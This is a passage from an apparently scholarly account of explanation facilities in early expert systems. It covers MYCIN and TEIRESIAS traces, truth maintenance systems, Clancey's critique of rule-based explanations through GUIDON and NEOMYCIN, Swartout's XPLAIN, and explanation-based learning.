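Someone repairing the program may find a list of failed rules more useful than a list of successful ones. TEIRESIAS showed failed rules in answer to HOW only during debugging, because other users would seldom want them. *Explanation* demonstrates this with a patient called Albert Hall. After 27 questions, MYCIN names two possible organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and the expert objects to the second.

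TEIRESIAS first displays the only rule that led to *Pseudomonas*. The rule has a strength of 0.3, and one of its conditions is that the organism's category is unknown. The expert uses HOW to ask about this condition and learns that two rules, 050 and 116, could have established the category but failed. Another HOW shows that the organism met three of Rule 050's conditions (gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative) but the infection was not hospital-acquired. The expert concludes that the program should have been able to work out the category of such an organism, and starts to enter a new rule.

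In the transcript, the expert traces a wrong diagnosis to its cause with three commands. But Davis had created the error for the demonstration by deleting a rule, and the expert is logged in as "Dr. Davis". The transcript shows how the commands work together, but it is not evidence that physicians could find errors they did not expect.

### Questions in ordinary English

Users could type WHY or HOW whenever MYCIN asked a question. To ask anything else, including the question about streptococcus, they typed a sentence into a separate part of the program called the general question answerer. Shortliffe wrote the first version and Carli Scott expanded it. Shortliffe relied on keywords rather than a full analysis of grammar, on the advice of Kenneth Colby, a Stanford researcher who had built a conversational program called PARRY.

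The question answerer had a dictionary of about 1,400 words used in the field of infectious diseases and about 50 sentence patterns. For the question "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?", it proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces each word with a standard synonym, so "decide" becomes "conclude".
2. It compares the sentence with its patterns. "When do you conclude" marks a request for rules, and the remaining words describe what those rules should conclude.
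3. It scores the attributes that the words might refer to. The attribute "contaminant" gets 4 points and goes through as the strongest candidate.
4. It finds the rules that draw a conclusion about this attribute, lists the numbers of all ten and offers to print any of them.

Questions about a particular patient fell into five types: what the value of an attribute was, how MYCIN obtained it, how MYCIN used it, why MYCIN did not look for it, and what a given rule contributed. Each type had its own routine and its own set of answer templates.

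These methods were crude, as MYCIN's builders acknowledged. They worked because the vocabulary was small and technical, and because users had to name the object they meant, such as "ORGANISM-1", instead of calling it "it".

### What each rule added to the case for *E. coli*

One of the five types asks how MYCIN knows something. When a user asks this about *E. coli*, the program lists three rules with the running total after each one. It also notes that the user had suggested *E. coli* in reply to question 9, with a certainty of 0.3. The totals show how the case built up but not how much each rule contributed. To find that, we can reverse the rule for combining certainty factors. If the total rises from a to c, the contribution b is

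b = (c − a) / (1 − a)

For Rule 021, this gives (0.47 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.24.

| Source | Running total | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own suggestion | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rule 021 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Rule 084 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Rule 003 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Rule 003's evidence was almost twice as strong as Rule 021's, but it raised the total by only slightly more (0.19 versus 0.17). The total was already closer to certainty when Rule 003 was applied, so comparing the totals alone would be misleading.

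Rule 003 has a strength of 0.9 in the hospital dialogue. If the same version was used here, its contribution of 0.42 means its weakest condition had a certainty of only about 0.47. The program must have had this figure to calculate the total, but the answer does not include it.

The final total of 0.74 partly reflects the physician's own suggestion. Without that suggestion, the three rules would have given 0.63, provided that none of them relied on it. The explanation shows this by listing the answer to question 9 alongside the rules, but a physician who saw only the final figure could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

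### Truth maintenance systems

The history tree was specific to MYCIN's way of reasoning, but truth maintenance systems apply a similar idea to any program that draws conclusions step by step. Jon Doyle, who coined the name in the late 1970s, divided the work between a problem solver, which makes inferences, and a component that records the reasons for each one.

In Doyle's system, each belief has one or more justifications, which are lists of the other beliefs that directly support it. "Justification" is narrower here than elsewhere because it records which beliefs a step depends on, not why the step is reasonable. A justification can also require that some belief be absent, as in "assume the battery is charged unless there is evidence against it". If two beliefs contradict each other, the system follows the justifications back to the assumptions behind them and withdraws one. It also withdraws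 any beliefs that have lost all their support as a result.

de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, added a second record. A justification gives only the step immediately before a belief, so anyone who wants to know what the belief ultimately rests on has to trace the chain back. De Kleer's system attaches this information directly to the belief as a label, which lists every minimal set of assumptions that is sufficient to support it. "Minimal" means that no assumption in the set is superfluous.

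The car with the clogged filter illustrates the difference. Suppose the program makes three assumptions: the fuel gauge works (G), the driver's account is accurate (D), and the mechanic's note refers to this car (M). The gauge shows a half-full tank, the driver reports spluttering, and the mechanic wrote that the filter is clogged.

| Belief | Justification | Label |
|---|---|---|
| There is petrol in the tank | The gauge reading, and G | {G} |
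| The engine was short of fuel | It spluttered | {D} |
| The filter is clogged | Petrol in the tank, and an engine short of fuel | {G, D} |
| The filter is clogged (second route) | The mechanic's note, and M | {M} |

The system combines the last two rows into a single label, {G, D} or {M}. A third line of reasoning that supported the same conclusion using G, D and another assumption would not change the label, because G and D are already sufficient.

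Now someone opens the tank and finds it empty. This contradicts the belief that there is petrol in it, which depends only on G. The system records {G} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot hold, and deletes every set containing G from every label. The belief in a clogged filter remains, with the label {M}. The program can therefore report that the diagnosis still stands and now depends entirely on the mechanic's note.

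De Kleer wanted such a system for finding faults in electronic circuits, where the assumptions are that each component works. If a prediction contradicts a measurement, at least one of the components the prediction depends on is faulty. The program must also track competing explanations at the same time, but Doyle's system kept only one consistent set of beliefs active and could not easily switch to another.

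The extra record can become very large, because n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible sets and some labels grow exponentially. If a conclusion needs 20 facts, and either of two separate assumptions can support each fact, the label has 2²⁰ minimal sets, or more than a million. *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving* describes a method that uses a cost function to limit the search, so that the number of sets explored grows only polynomially even where the full labels would grow exponentially. Explanations also need some limit of this kind, because nobody could read a million alternative reasons.

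A label shows what a belief depends on, which MYCIN's users could find out only by typing HOW repeatedly. The program would still need a record of goals to answer WHY, because a label does not show what the program was trying to find out when it asked for a fact.

### What makes the answers faithful

When a user typed WHY, MYCIN displayed a translation of the same LISP rule it was about to run. Because nobody wrote the explanations separately, changing a rule also changed its explanation. If an expert changed the strength of Rule 037 from 0.8 to 0.6, both the next diagnosis and the next explanation would use 0.6. The inference engine also recorded the entries in the history tree as it tried each rule. A truth maintenance system can give similar assurance that its explanations match the reasoning only if the problem solver reports all its inferences, because the system treats each statement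 as a bare symbol and cannot check the reasons it receives.

The design of TEIRESIAS put accuracy ahead of clarity and convenience, and *Explanation* admits to a temptation to "dress things up just a bit". The first eight or nine questions of a consultation tested this priority because they came from a start-up routine, not from the usual search through the rules. If a user asked why MYCIN had asked for the site of a culture, TEIRESIAS replied that the site was one of two standard facts about any culture, and then mentioned the conclusions for which it might be useful later. Quoting one of the many rules that use the site would have sounded reasonable, but none of those rules had prompted the question.

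The guarantee was weaker for some answers than for others. To explain how it would establish something in the future, TEIRESIAS used special code that imitated the inference engine. The explanation routines could read the rules but not the engine, so the "why not" answers depended on what the programmers knew about the engine and had built into the routines. Almost any change to the engine meant rewriting part of the explanation code. If the programmers overlooked something, the program would still print genuine rules but give a false account of why it had used or ignored them. TEIRESIAS could not explain much of the final choice of drugs, because that was made by complex LISP code that weighed the number of drugs against their side effects and coverage.

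A trace can also be faithful without explaining much. A programmer could record every multiplication and addition in a neural network, and the record would be as faithful as any rule trace. *Explanation* anticipated this problem for numerical programs in general, noting that replaying the arithmetic for a complex electrical circuit would reveal little of the reasoning and teach little physics. MYCIN's traces were readable because the rules used physicians' own terms, but the traces could contain only what the physicians had put into those rules.

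## What a rule trace leaves out

Clancey discovered how much the physicians had left out of MYCIN's rules when he tried to teach medical students with them. His program GUIDON, the subject of his doctoral dissertation (Clancey, 1979), discussed a case with a student and used MYCIN's rules as the material to be taught. GUIDON added about 200 teaching rules that determined what to say next. These contained nothing about medicine, and Clancey needed about an hour to switch the tutor from infections to structural engineering.

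He had expected a routine application of MYCIN's explanation facility, and was surprised by how little it could do for a student.

### A reasonable answer that GUIDON rejected

In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) describes a dialogue he calls pivotal. It concerns a 34-year-old patient with early signs of meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain. The student suggests the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* and cites the patient's age. GUIDON replies that the age is not evidence for this conclusion. Yet one of MYCIN's rules names *Neisseria* as a possible cause in patients between 15 and 55.

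GUIDON went wrong because MYCIN could not apply that rule yet. Some of the rule's other conditions were still unknown, and nothing in the rule showed that age was the actual evidence and the rest were preliminaries. Treating every age condition as evidence would not have helped. In Rule 535, which links alcoholism to another bacterium, *Diplococcus*, in patients over 17, the evidence is the alcoholism. The age condition stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic.

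The student had also reasoned in a different order from MYCIN. A few signs had suggested meningitis, and the patient's age then suggested an organism. MYCIN considered organisms only after it had collected all the evidence on whether the patient had meningitis and whether the meningitis was bacterial. GUIDON had no description of either approach, so it could not recognise the student's.

Clancey based his conclusions on dialogues like this one and a close study of the rules, not on measurements of what students learned. The dialogue is enough to show this fault, because GUIDON's reply conflicts with a rule in its own knowledge base.

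### The steroids rule

Clancey's main example is Rule 543. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, gives it in this form:

- If the infection is meningitis,
- and the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial,
- and the meningitis is bacterial,
- and the patient is receiving corticosteroids,
- then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

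In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether a patient called J. Smith is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types WHY three times, and MYCIN prints three rules:

1. If J. Smith is not a compromised host, he is not immunosuppressed (Rule 343).
2. If he is not immunosuppressed, he has not received steroids (Rule 395).
3. If he is receiving steroids, the organisms in Rule 543 are possible causes.

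This trace is faithful but puzzling. Steroids suppress the immune system, so Rule 395 goes from the effect back to the cause. The rule makes sense as a way to save questions, because if the user answers no to the general question, MYCIN can rule out steroids without asking about them. MYCIN could not record that purpose. The user also doesn't learn why steroids point to *E. coli* in particular, or why the subject came up at this stage.

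Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support.

| Missing knowledge | What it adds to the steroids rule | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Look for factors that would widen the list of possible diagnoses. | Why ask about this now? |
| Structure | Steroids are one of several things that weaken a patient's defences. The three organisms are gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. | How does this rule relate to the others? |
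| Support | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. | Why is the rule correct? |

A strategic explanation describes strategy, and a justification gives support. Structure lets a program apply a general strategy to a particular subject. For example, a program can follow the advice "consider common causes first" only if it has a record of which causes are common. MYCIN had very little of this knowledge in explicit form, and its knowledge base did not even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

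### Strategy in the order of the conditions

The order of a rule's conditions mattered in MYCIN because the program investigated them one after another. Rule 543 puts meningitis before bacterial meningitis, so MYCIN settled the more general question first. If the author had reversed the two conditions, the rule would have been logically equivalent, but MYCIN could have started to investigate the type of meningitis in a patient who did not have meningitis.

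The whole rule base follows the same plan. MYCIN established whether there was an infection, then what kind it was, then whether it was bacterial, and finally which bacteria to treat. Physicians would recognise this as a sensible way to work, but nobody had written it down. Clancey recovered it by drawing the tree of goals that the rules produced and listing the order in which MYCIN settled them. A trace could show that MYCIN had dealt with meningitis first, but not why.

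Sometimes there was no reason for the order in which MYCIN tried its rules. When several rules had conclusions about the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had typed the rules in. It considered alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543) only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first. Clancey's 1981 report calls this order "completely arbitrary".

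One consultation shows the effect on the questions. MYCIN asked about alcoholism, which bears on *Diplococcus*, then asked three questions that bear on a different organism, *Haemophilus influenzae*, before returning to *Diplococcus* to ask whether the patient's spleen had been removed. The diagnosis did not suffer, because MYCIN tried all the relevant rules. But a student who hoped to learn how to question a patient would have found no plan in this sequence. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was numbered 535 and the steroids rule 543.

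### The tetracycline rule

Clancey had been worrying about the reasons behind individual rules since 1975. He joined the MYCIN project that January, and by April he had written an essay about one rule: if the patient is less than eight years old, do not prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

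The missing steps are these:

1. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation.
2. The teeth become permanently discoloured.
3. People do not want discoloured teeth, so this counts as an undesirable change to the body.
4. The physician should therefore avoid the drug.

The first two steps are chemistry and biology, and the third is a social judgement. MYCIN could give its advice without them because they are the same for every child.

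The reasons for a rule matter when a case is unusual. Suppose a young child has a life-threatening infection and the only drug available is tetracycline, which the rule forbids. A physician who knows that the danger is discoloured teeth can decide to break the rule, but someone who knows only the rule cannot tell whether the drug would be worse than the infection. Clancey also gives the age limit as seven in some places and eight in others, and nothing in the rule shows how much the difference matters.

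Each step in an explanation can itself be explained, down to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey concluded that people are satisfied when an explanation reaches something they already understand. Most readers accept "it discolours children's teeth" as a reason not to give a child tetracycline, without asking about the molecules involved.

### Four kinds of justification

Not every rule needs a chain of causes. Clancey found four kinds of justification among MYCIN's rules:

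| Kind | Example | Why the rule holds |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* (0.6). | Members of this class have these properties. |
| Cause | A patient on steroids may have meningitis from *E. coli*. | One condition leads to the other. |
| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant. | It is common knowledge. |
| Domain fact | If a patient takes a drug by mouth and the gut absorbs it poorly, the patient has not received it adequately. | It follows from the medical definition of "adequately". |

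For three of these kinds, stating the property, fact or definition is usually enough. Causal rules need more explanation, and some of their causes are better understood than others. Some rules record only a correlation, others record a known complication whose exact conditions are unclear, and a few rest on a well-understood mechanism. Most of MYCIN's causal rules concerned complications.

Clancey wrote a small program to explain the 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a standard course of events: an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and produces symptoms. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that blood can carry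 it from the lungs to the membranes around the brain. Most rules gave evidence for only one step in the sequence, so even these explanations relied on the reader's medical knowledge.

### NEOMYCIN's separate strategy

Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN to make the strategy explicit. In their paper *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger describe the system as a psychological model of diagnosis, intended to help a teaching program interpret what students do. Much of the strategy came from Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. Clancey and Letsinger taped his classes and noticed that much of his advice contained no medical terms. For example, he told students to ask a few general questions before concentrating on one possibility.

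MYCIN could already express strategy in metarules, which are rules about how to use other rules. Davis had introduced them, but his examples mixed strategy with medical knowledge. Meta-Rule 002 applies to pelvic abscesses and recommends trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. It leaves out the reasons for this order, which are that common causes should come first and that Enterobacteriaceae are the more common cause of pelvic infections. Another infection would need its own metarule, which would also leave out the principle about common causes.

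NEOMYCIN stores its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical knowledge. One of its metarules is "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them", which follows a metarule for common causes. The medical knowledge base lists the unusual causes of each disease. When bacterial meningitis is a possible diagnosis, the program looks up its unusual causes, finds the gram-negative rods among them and investigates those. It can ask the general question of whether the patient's defences are weakened before it asks about a particular cause, as a physician would.

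*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) reports that NEOMYCIN had 74 metarules, grouped into 30 tasks such as testing a hypothesis. None of the metarules mentioned medicine. The program recorded each task and metarule it used, so it could answer a WHY question by naming the current task and the reason for it.

In one consultation, a 42-year-old woman has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asks whether she has been in hospital recently. When the user types WHY, the program replies that it is trying to "round out the diagnostic information" with a general look at her medical history, and that some useful general questions remain. MYCIN would have printed a medical rule in response. NEOMYCIN's answer describes a method that a student could use with another patient.

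The program could also combine strategy with the facts of the case. It explains a question about fever by saying that it is trying to decide whether Mary has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Later it asks about granulomas, small clusters of inflamed tissue, as part of the same task of testing a hypothesis, this time tuberculosis. It describes this evidence more cautiously, as making the disease "more likely". The program produces these explanations by translating into English the metarules it used to choose the questions, so they are faithful for the same reason as MYCIN's traces.

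### Why plain translation was not enough

NEOMYCIN's strategy was now explicit, but translating it into English was not enough to produce useful explanations. When the program prompts for the severity of Mary's headache, the user can request an abstract reason, which begins "A datum that can be requested is a characterizing feature of the recent finding". This is accurate, but few physicians or students would learn much from it. The concrete version is easier to read, though the user learns from it only that severity is a characterizing feature of headache.

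The amount of detail was another problem. A user who asks how NEOMYCIN is deciding whether Mary has tuberculosis gets a list of eight steps, four of which are to give "thorough consideration to any recent findings". Hasling and colleagues acknowledge that explanations that gave the lowest-level reasons, such as that the program always asks the user before trying certain rules, were "uninformative for most users".

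Trials of NEOMYCIN showed that people had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate its strategic explanations, though Hasling and colleagues give no figures. The finding matters because they wanted to use the system for teaching. A student who does not know the common causes of meningitis gains little from advice to consider them first, so the strategic explanations had to accompany medical teaching rather than replace it.

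The group made several repairs. Users could identify themselves as experts in medicine or in the system, and the program changed its vocabulary to match. For a physician, "triggers" became "is strongly associated with". A later explanation program, which Clancey describes in his 1986 review, skipped most of the routine steps. It mentioned a task only when the program moved to something new, for example from a list of diseases to a single disease.

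The metarules themselves caused other difficulties. They used different variable names for the same kind of thing, which did not affect diagnosis but meant the explanation program could not recognize that both names referred to a hypothesis. Strategy was also implicit again in the order of the rules. NEOMYCIN compared a disease with its alternatives before looking at its subtypes only because the metarules happened to be in that order. The program could not explain this preference, just as MYCIN could not explain why it considered meningitis before bacterial meningitis.

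### What the experts could not say

Clancey's remedy assumes that someone can supply the missing reasons. Strategy was easier to obtain than support, at least from a teacher as articulate as Beckett. The group found that physicians asked to justify rules they believed and followed "very often can't explain why the rules are correct". Other physicians answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took.

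*Additional Knowledge Structures*, another chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, explains the gaps differently. It says the builders had often discussed more detailed rules but deliberately left out steps that would improve neither the treatment advice nor a physician's understanding of the program. The two explanations may apply to different rules, and the gaps they describe have to be filled differently. The builders can restore a step they left out, but if the expert never thinks about a step, someone has to reconstruct it from medical science, and the result describes the disease rather than the expert's reasoning.

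Experts often use causal knowledge to check or reconsider a decision rather than to make it. Physicians routinely prescribe the diuretic furosemide for heart failure and think about how it works only if the patient fails to respond. Clancey found that they also use causal arguments to check a diagnosis they have already made, for instance by working out how a bacterium could have travelled from the lungs to the blood. He therefore advised against rewriting MYCIN's rules as long causal chains, because the program would have had to look for evidence of steps that physicians normally assume. He preferred to store the causal knowledge alongside the rules.

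A false justification can still be useful. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research discredited this explanation for the low glucose, but the sign remained valid and the phrase still helped students remember it. In the terms used for learned models, the justification was plausible but not true.

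Clancey had originally treated support as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but in 1993 he called it a design rationale, an account of why the builders chose one version of a model over another. He argued that a good rationale should describe how the previous version had failed in use. In his view, no single justification could prove a rule correct, because people could offer any number of reasons for or against it as circumstances changed. He still defended the division into strategy, structure and support, but regretted calling the strategies "domain-independent" and preferred "domain-general".

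The justification for withholding tetracycline from a child combines a fact with a judgement. Whether the drug discolours growing teeth is a factual question with the same answer for every user of the program, but whether discolouration is a good enough reason to withhold it depends on how ill the child is and what else is available. A support explanation that presents both as facts hides a judgement that the physician may need to make again.

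Clancey also changed his mind about how to teach with MYCIN. He wrote that if he had held his later view in 1975, he would have shown students what the program could do and then challenged them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic and explain why it failed.

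## Justifications that keep the reasons behind a program

Clancey looked for the reasons behind MYCIN's rules after physicians had written them. William Swartout, then at MIT, tried to record such reasons while a program was being built. His test case was the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat.

Digitalis is hard to prescribe because an effective dose is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it. Low potassium in the blood, for example, increases the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis has the same effect, and the two together can cause ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The Advisor therefore reduced the dose for patients with low potassium.

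### Why the reasons never entered the code

In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows tried the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered himself. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) sorted the questions into three types: how the program calculated something, why its actions were reasonable, and what its own questions meant. One user asked why the dose was temporarily reduced, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The trials were informal, so they don't show how often people asked each question.

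The Advisor could answer only the first type of question. Like MYCIN, it translated its code and a record of its steps into English. High calcium affects the heart in the same way as low potassium, so the program also asked for the patient's calcium level. If the user typed "why?", it did not mention the heart and replied only that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium.

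*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares a program that lacks the reasons for its steps to a cook following a recipe. A cook can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for, and a program can reduce a dose without any record of how calcium affects the heart. The programmer needed that knowledge to write the code, but the code could run without it. Clancey found the same gap in MYCIN and called the missing knowledge "support".

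### Writing the reasons down by hand

The simplest remedy is to store an English explanation with each part of the program and display it on request. According to Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, most commercial tools for building expert systems explained their rules only this way. Tong used stored text in JEMAH, a system that translated English into Malay. Each grammar rule had a record with its author, the date of its last change, and a short and a long description. But stored text contains a justification only if somebody writes one, and the descriptions in Tong's sample output, such as "constructs an infinitive clause", state what the rules do but not why they are right.

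Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, proposed routinely recording the reason for each rule by writing "if, then, because" rules. They observed that the first interviews with an expert often provide better material for explanations than for solving problems. Builders later strip this material out, much as a compiler strips the comments from a program. Fennel and Johannes wanted each rule stored with its origin, its last update and the cases that led to it. They also suggested using a rule's certainty factor to guide how much to explain. A factor of 1 probably marks a definition, which needs little explanation, while any other value reflects a judgement and needs more.

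Free text can record reasons that would be hard to formalise, such as a budget limit that influenced a rule, but nothing ensures that the text matches the code. The original Digitalis Advisor multiplied the dose by 0.75 if the calcium level was above 10, whereas the version that Swartout's system later produced used a factor of 0.8 and a threshold of 11. The program would have kept displaying a stored sentence with the old figures until somebody noticed. The programmers would also have had to anticipate every question, since the program could display the sentences but not reason with them.

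### How XPLAIN wrote a program and kept the reasons

Swartout's solution was to have the computer write the advice program and record how it did so. His system, XPLAIN, started from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contained facts about causes, such as the effect of low potassium on automaticity. The domain principles were general methods for acting on those facts. Swartout compared this division to medical school, where students spend two years learning facts in class and two more learning procedures from experienced physicians.

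The principle for avoiding an overdose had three parts:

- Goal: anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- Rationale: find anything about the patient that causes a dangerous change which a higher level of the drug also causes.
- Prototype method: if the patient has this finding, reduce the dose, and otherwise maintain it.

The principle mentions neither digitalis nor potassium. An automatic programming component, the Writer, turned it into code for low potassium as follows:

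1. The Writer began with the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it down into more specific goals, including "anticipate digitalis toxicity".
2. It looked for a principle with a matching goal and found the one above.
3. It compared the rationale with the domain model. Low potassium fitted because it increases automaticity, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, and extra digitalis does the same. High calcium fitted too.
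4. It filled in the prototype method once for each match. One copy became "if potassium is low, reduce the dose of digitalis, and otherwise maintain it".
5. It then had to decide what to do with patients who had both problems. The domain model showed that neither problem causes the other and that their effects add up, so it placed the two checks one after the other and allowed two reductions.
6. It continued to break down the remaining goals, such as finding out whether potassium was low, until only built-in operations like multiplication were left.

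Step 5 also limited how the program could reduce a dose. If each check subtracted a fixed amount, two reductions might make the dose negative. The Writer therefore used multiplication, so that no number of reductions could take the dose below zero. In one of Swartout's examples, high calcium reduces a dose of 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. A second reduction by the same factor would give 0.16.

The Writer saved all these steps in a tree called the refinement structure, with the most general goal at the top and the built-in operations at the bottom. When the finished program prompts for the potassium level and the user types "why?", it draws each part of its answer from this tree or from the knowledge used to build it.

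| Part of the answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. | The goal above the current step |
| Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and so does extra digitalis. | The rationale, with facts from the domain model filled in |
| If potassium is low, the system therefore reduces the dose. | The prototype method, with the same facts filled in |

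The old program's answer about calcium covers only the first row. XPLAIN's answer covers all three, but it is shorter than its answer about potassium because the system keeps track of what it has already explained. XPLAIN states that high calcium "also" increases automaticity and points out the similarity to potassium.

XPLAIN's justifications were also faithful to the program. The fact about potassium in the answer is the same one the Writer used to create the check. Deleting that fact from the domain model and running the Writer again would remove both the check and the explanation.

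The tree also let XPLAIN hide bookkeeping steps from physicians. The old program's explanation of a thyroid check described adding a disease to one list and removing it from another, but indicated the lower dose only by mentioning a "factor of reduction" of 0.67. In XPLAIN, the developer could mark a bookkeeping step once, in the general principle, as being of interest only to programmers, and every copy of the step inherited the mark.

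### An error that came to light, and some missing reasons

Writing down the reasons exposed a medical mistake in the original program. The Advisor had treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as another condition that makes patients sensitive to digitalis. But myxedema did not meet the requirement that its effects add to those of the other conditions. Swartout checked the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, but does not increase sensitivity to it. The program should have accounted for myxedema when calculating how quickly the patient excretes the drug. The original program could explain its thyroid check in detail, but that explanation had not revealed the error.

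XPLAIN still left some reasons out. When a program needed numerical weights, the developer typed them in, so the system could explain why it lowered the dose for high calcium, but not why it lowered it by a fifth. It also combined the signs of poisoning into a score by multiplying highly specific signs by 4, moderately specific signs by 2 and non-specific signs by 1. It could print this formula for a physician but could not justify the weights. Nor could it explain the checks in step 5, although whether the effects of two conditions add up is a medical question. Swartout rebuilt only parts of the Advisor, mainly those that anticipated and assessed poisoning, and reported no test of whether physicians understood or used the new answers better.

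Swartout also wanted future versions to be able to simplify their explanations. Newer versions of the Advisor reduced the dose gradually as potassium fell, whereas older ones applied a fixed reduction below a threshold. The older method is easier to understand, so a system that kept its earlier versions could describe that method first and then correct the description. He called these simplifications "white lies", which would make the explanation more plausible but temporarily unfaithful.

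### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout continued this work at the University of Southern California with Cécile Paris, Johanna Moore and others on the Explainable Expert Systems project. Neches, Swartout and Moore argued in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* that unrecorded design reasoning made programs hard to maintain as well as hard to explain. Recording every design decision was unrealistic, so the project concentrated on those that matter for explanations, as Swartout, Paris and Moore put it in *Explanations in knowledge systems*.

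The main technical advance was that the system could restate a goal when it had no method for achieving it. The final report, by Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, illustrates this with a program that suggests improvements to code in the Lisp programming language. One suggestion is to replace the instruction `setq` with `setf`. Both store a value, but `setq` works only with simple named variables, while `setf` also works with other storage locations, such as the first item of a list. A conventional expert system would simply have had a rule recommending the replacement. The new system derived it:

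1. The user wants code that is easier to maintain. A general plan for improving any quality of a program turns this into the goal of applying the changes that improve maintainability.
2. The system has no plan for that goal. But its domain model divides all changes into local ones, which affect a single expression, and distributed ones, so it splits the goal in two.
3. It has no plan for the local changes either. The domain model defines a change that improves maintainability as one whose replacement has a more general use than the original, and the system restates the goal in those terms.
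4. It lists the individual changes that fit this definition, including `setq` to `setf`, and finds a plan for each.

If the user asks why the replacement makes the code easier to maintain, the system uses the record of step 3 to give the definition and describe the difference between the two instructions. Paris concedes that some programmers will disagree with this recommendation, and argues that the reason is then especially important. A programmer who sees the definition can object that the more general instruction is not always easier to maintain. A programmer who saw only the recommendation could not tell that the disagreement was about a definition.

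Changes also became more local, because a developer could edit a fact or a plan and let the system derive the program again instead of hunting for every affected rule. However, the project built only demonstration-size systems: the Lisp adviser and prototypes for diagnosing computer networks and for intensive-care cardiology. It did not show that the method would work for a knowledge base as large as a hospital or company would need.

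### Proving a rule from a single example

In the 1980s, some machine learning researchers used a method called explanation-based learning to create new rules. The method takes one example of a concept, proves that the example fits the concept's definition, and turns that proof, called the "explanation", into a general rule.

*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) demonstrates the method with a red box on a blue end table. The program starts with a definition that says one object is safe to stack on another if the lower one is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. It also has a domain theory, a set of facts and rules about weight. The finished rule may refer only to properties that are easy to check, such as volume and density.

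1. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so it weighs 0.1.
2. The domain theory gives end tables a default weight of 5.
3. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table and therefore safe to stack on it.
4. The program works back through the proof and replaces the box's particular values with the conditions that each step requires. The result is that any object with volume v and density d is safe to stack on an end table if v × d < 5.

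The proof does not use the colours or owners of the two objects, so they do not appear in the rule. A method that looks for similarities among many examples would have to test a huge number of simpler features before it tried the product of volume and density. It also could not provide a reason why the product matters, whereas here the proof justifies the rule.

The proof is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Suppose an end table has a volume of 10 and a density of 0.2, so it weighs 2. A box weighing 3 satisfies the new rule because 3 is less than the default weight of 5, but the box is heavier than the table. Mitchell and colleagues call this theory inconsistent because it gives two weights for one object. They describe two other problems. Theories of the stock market are incomplete, so they can't be used to prove that a share will double in value. The rules of chess are complete,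 but proving that an opening move is good would take far too long.

A program can also learn by watching an expert. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, point out that it is much easier to understand someone else's solution than to invent one. For example, the hint "try tungsten" would greatly help someone trying to design an electric light. The expert does not have to put the method into words, which Clancey's physicians had often been unable to do. But the program still needs a domain theory to work out why each action was appropriate, and it may copy inefficient steps along with useful ones.

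DeJong and Mooney also show how a proof can help repair a bad rule. An earlier program had learned, partly from knowledge about suitcases, that a handle makes a cup easy to lift. It would therefore accept a cup with a handle like that of a small pail, even though the hand holding it gets in the way of drinking. A program that had kept its proof could trace the failure to the step about lifting and restrict the rule there. They proposed this as future research because they knew of no system that did it.

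### Somebody has to supply the theory

XPLAIN, Explainable Expert Systems and explanation-based learning require somebody to supply an explicit theory of the subject that a program can reason with. Stored text takes less work to supply because an ordinary sentence is enough, but somebody still has to know the reason.

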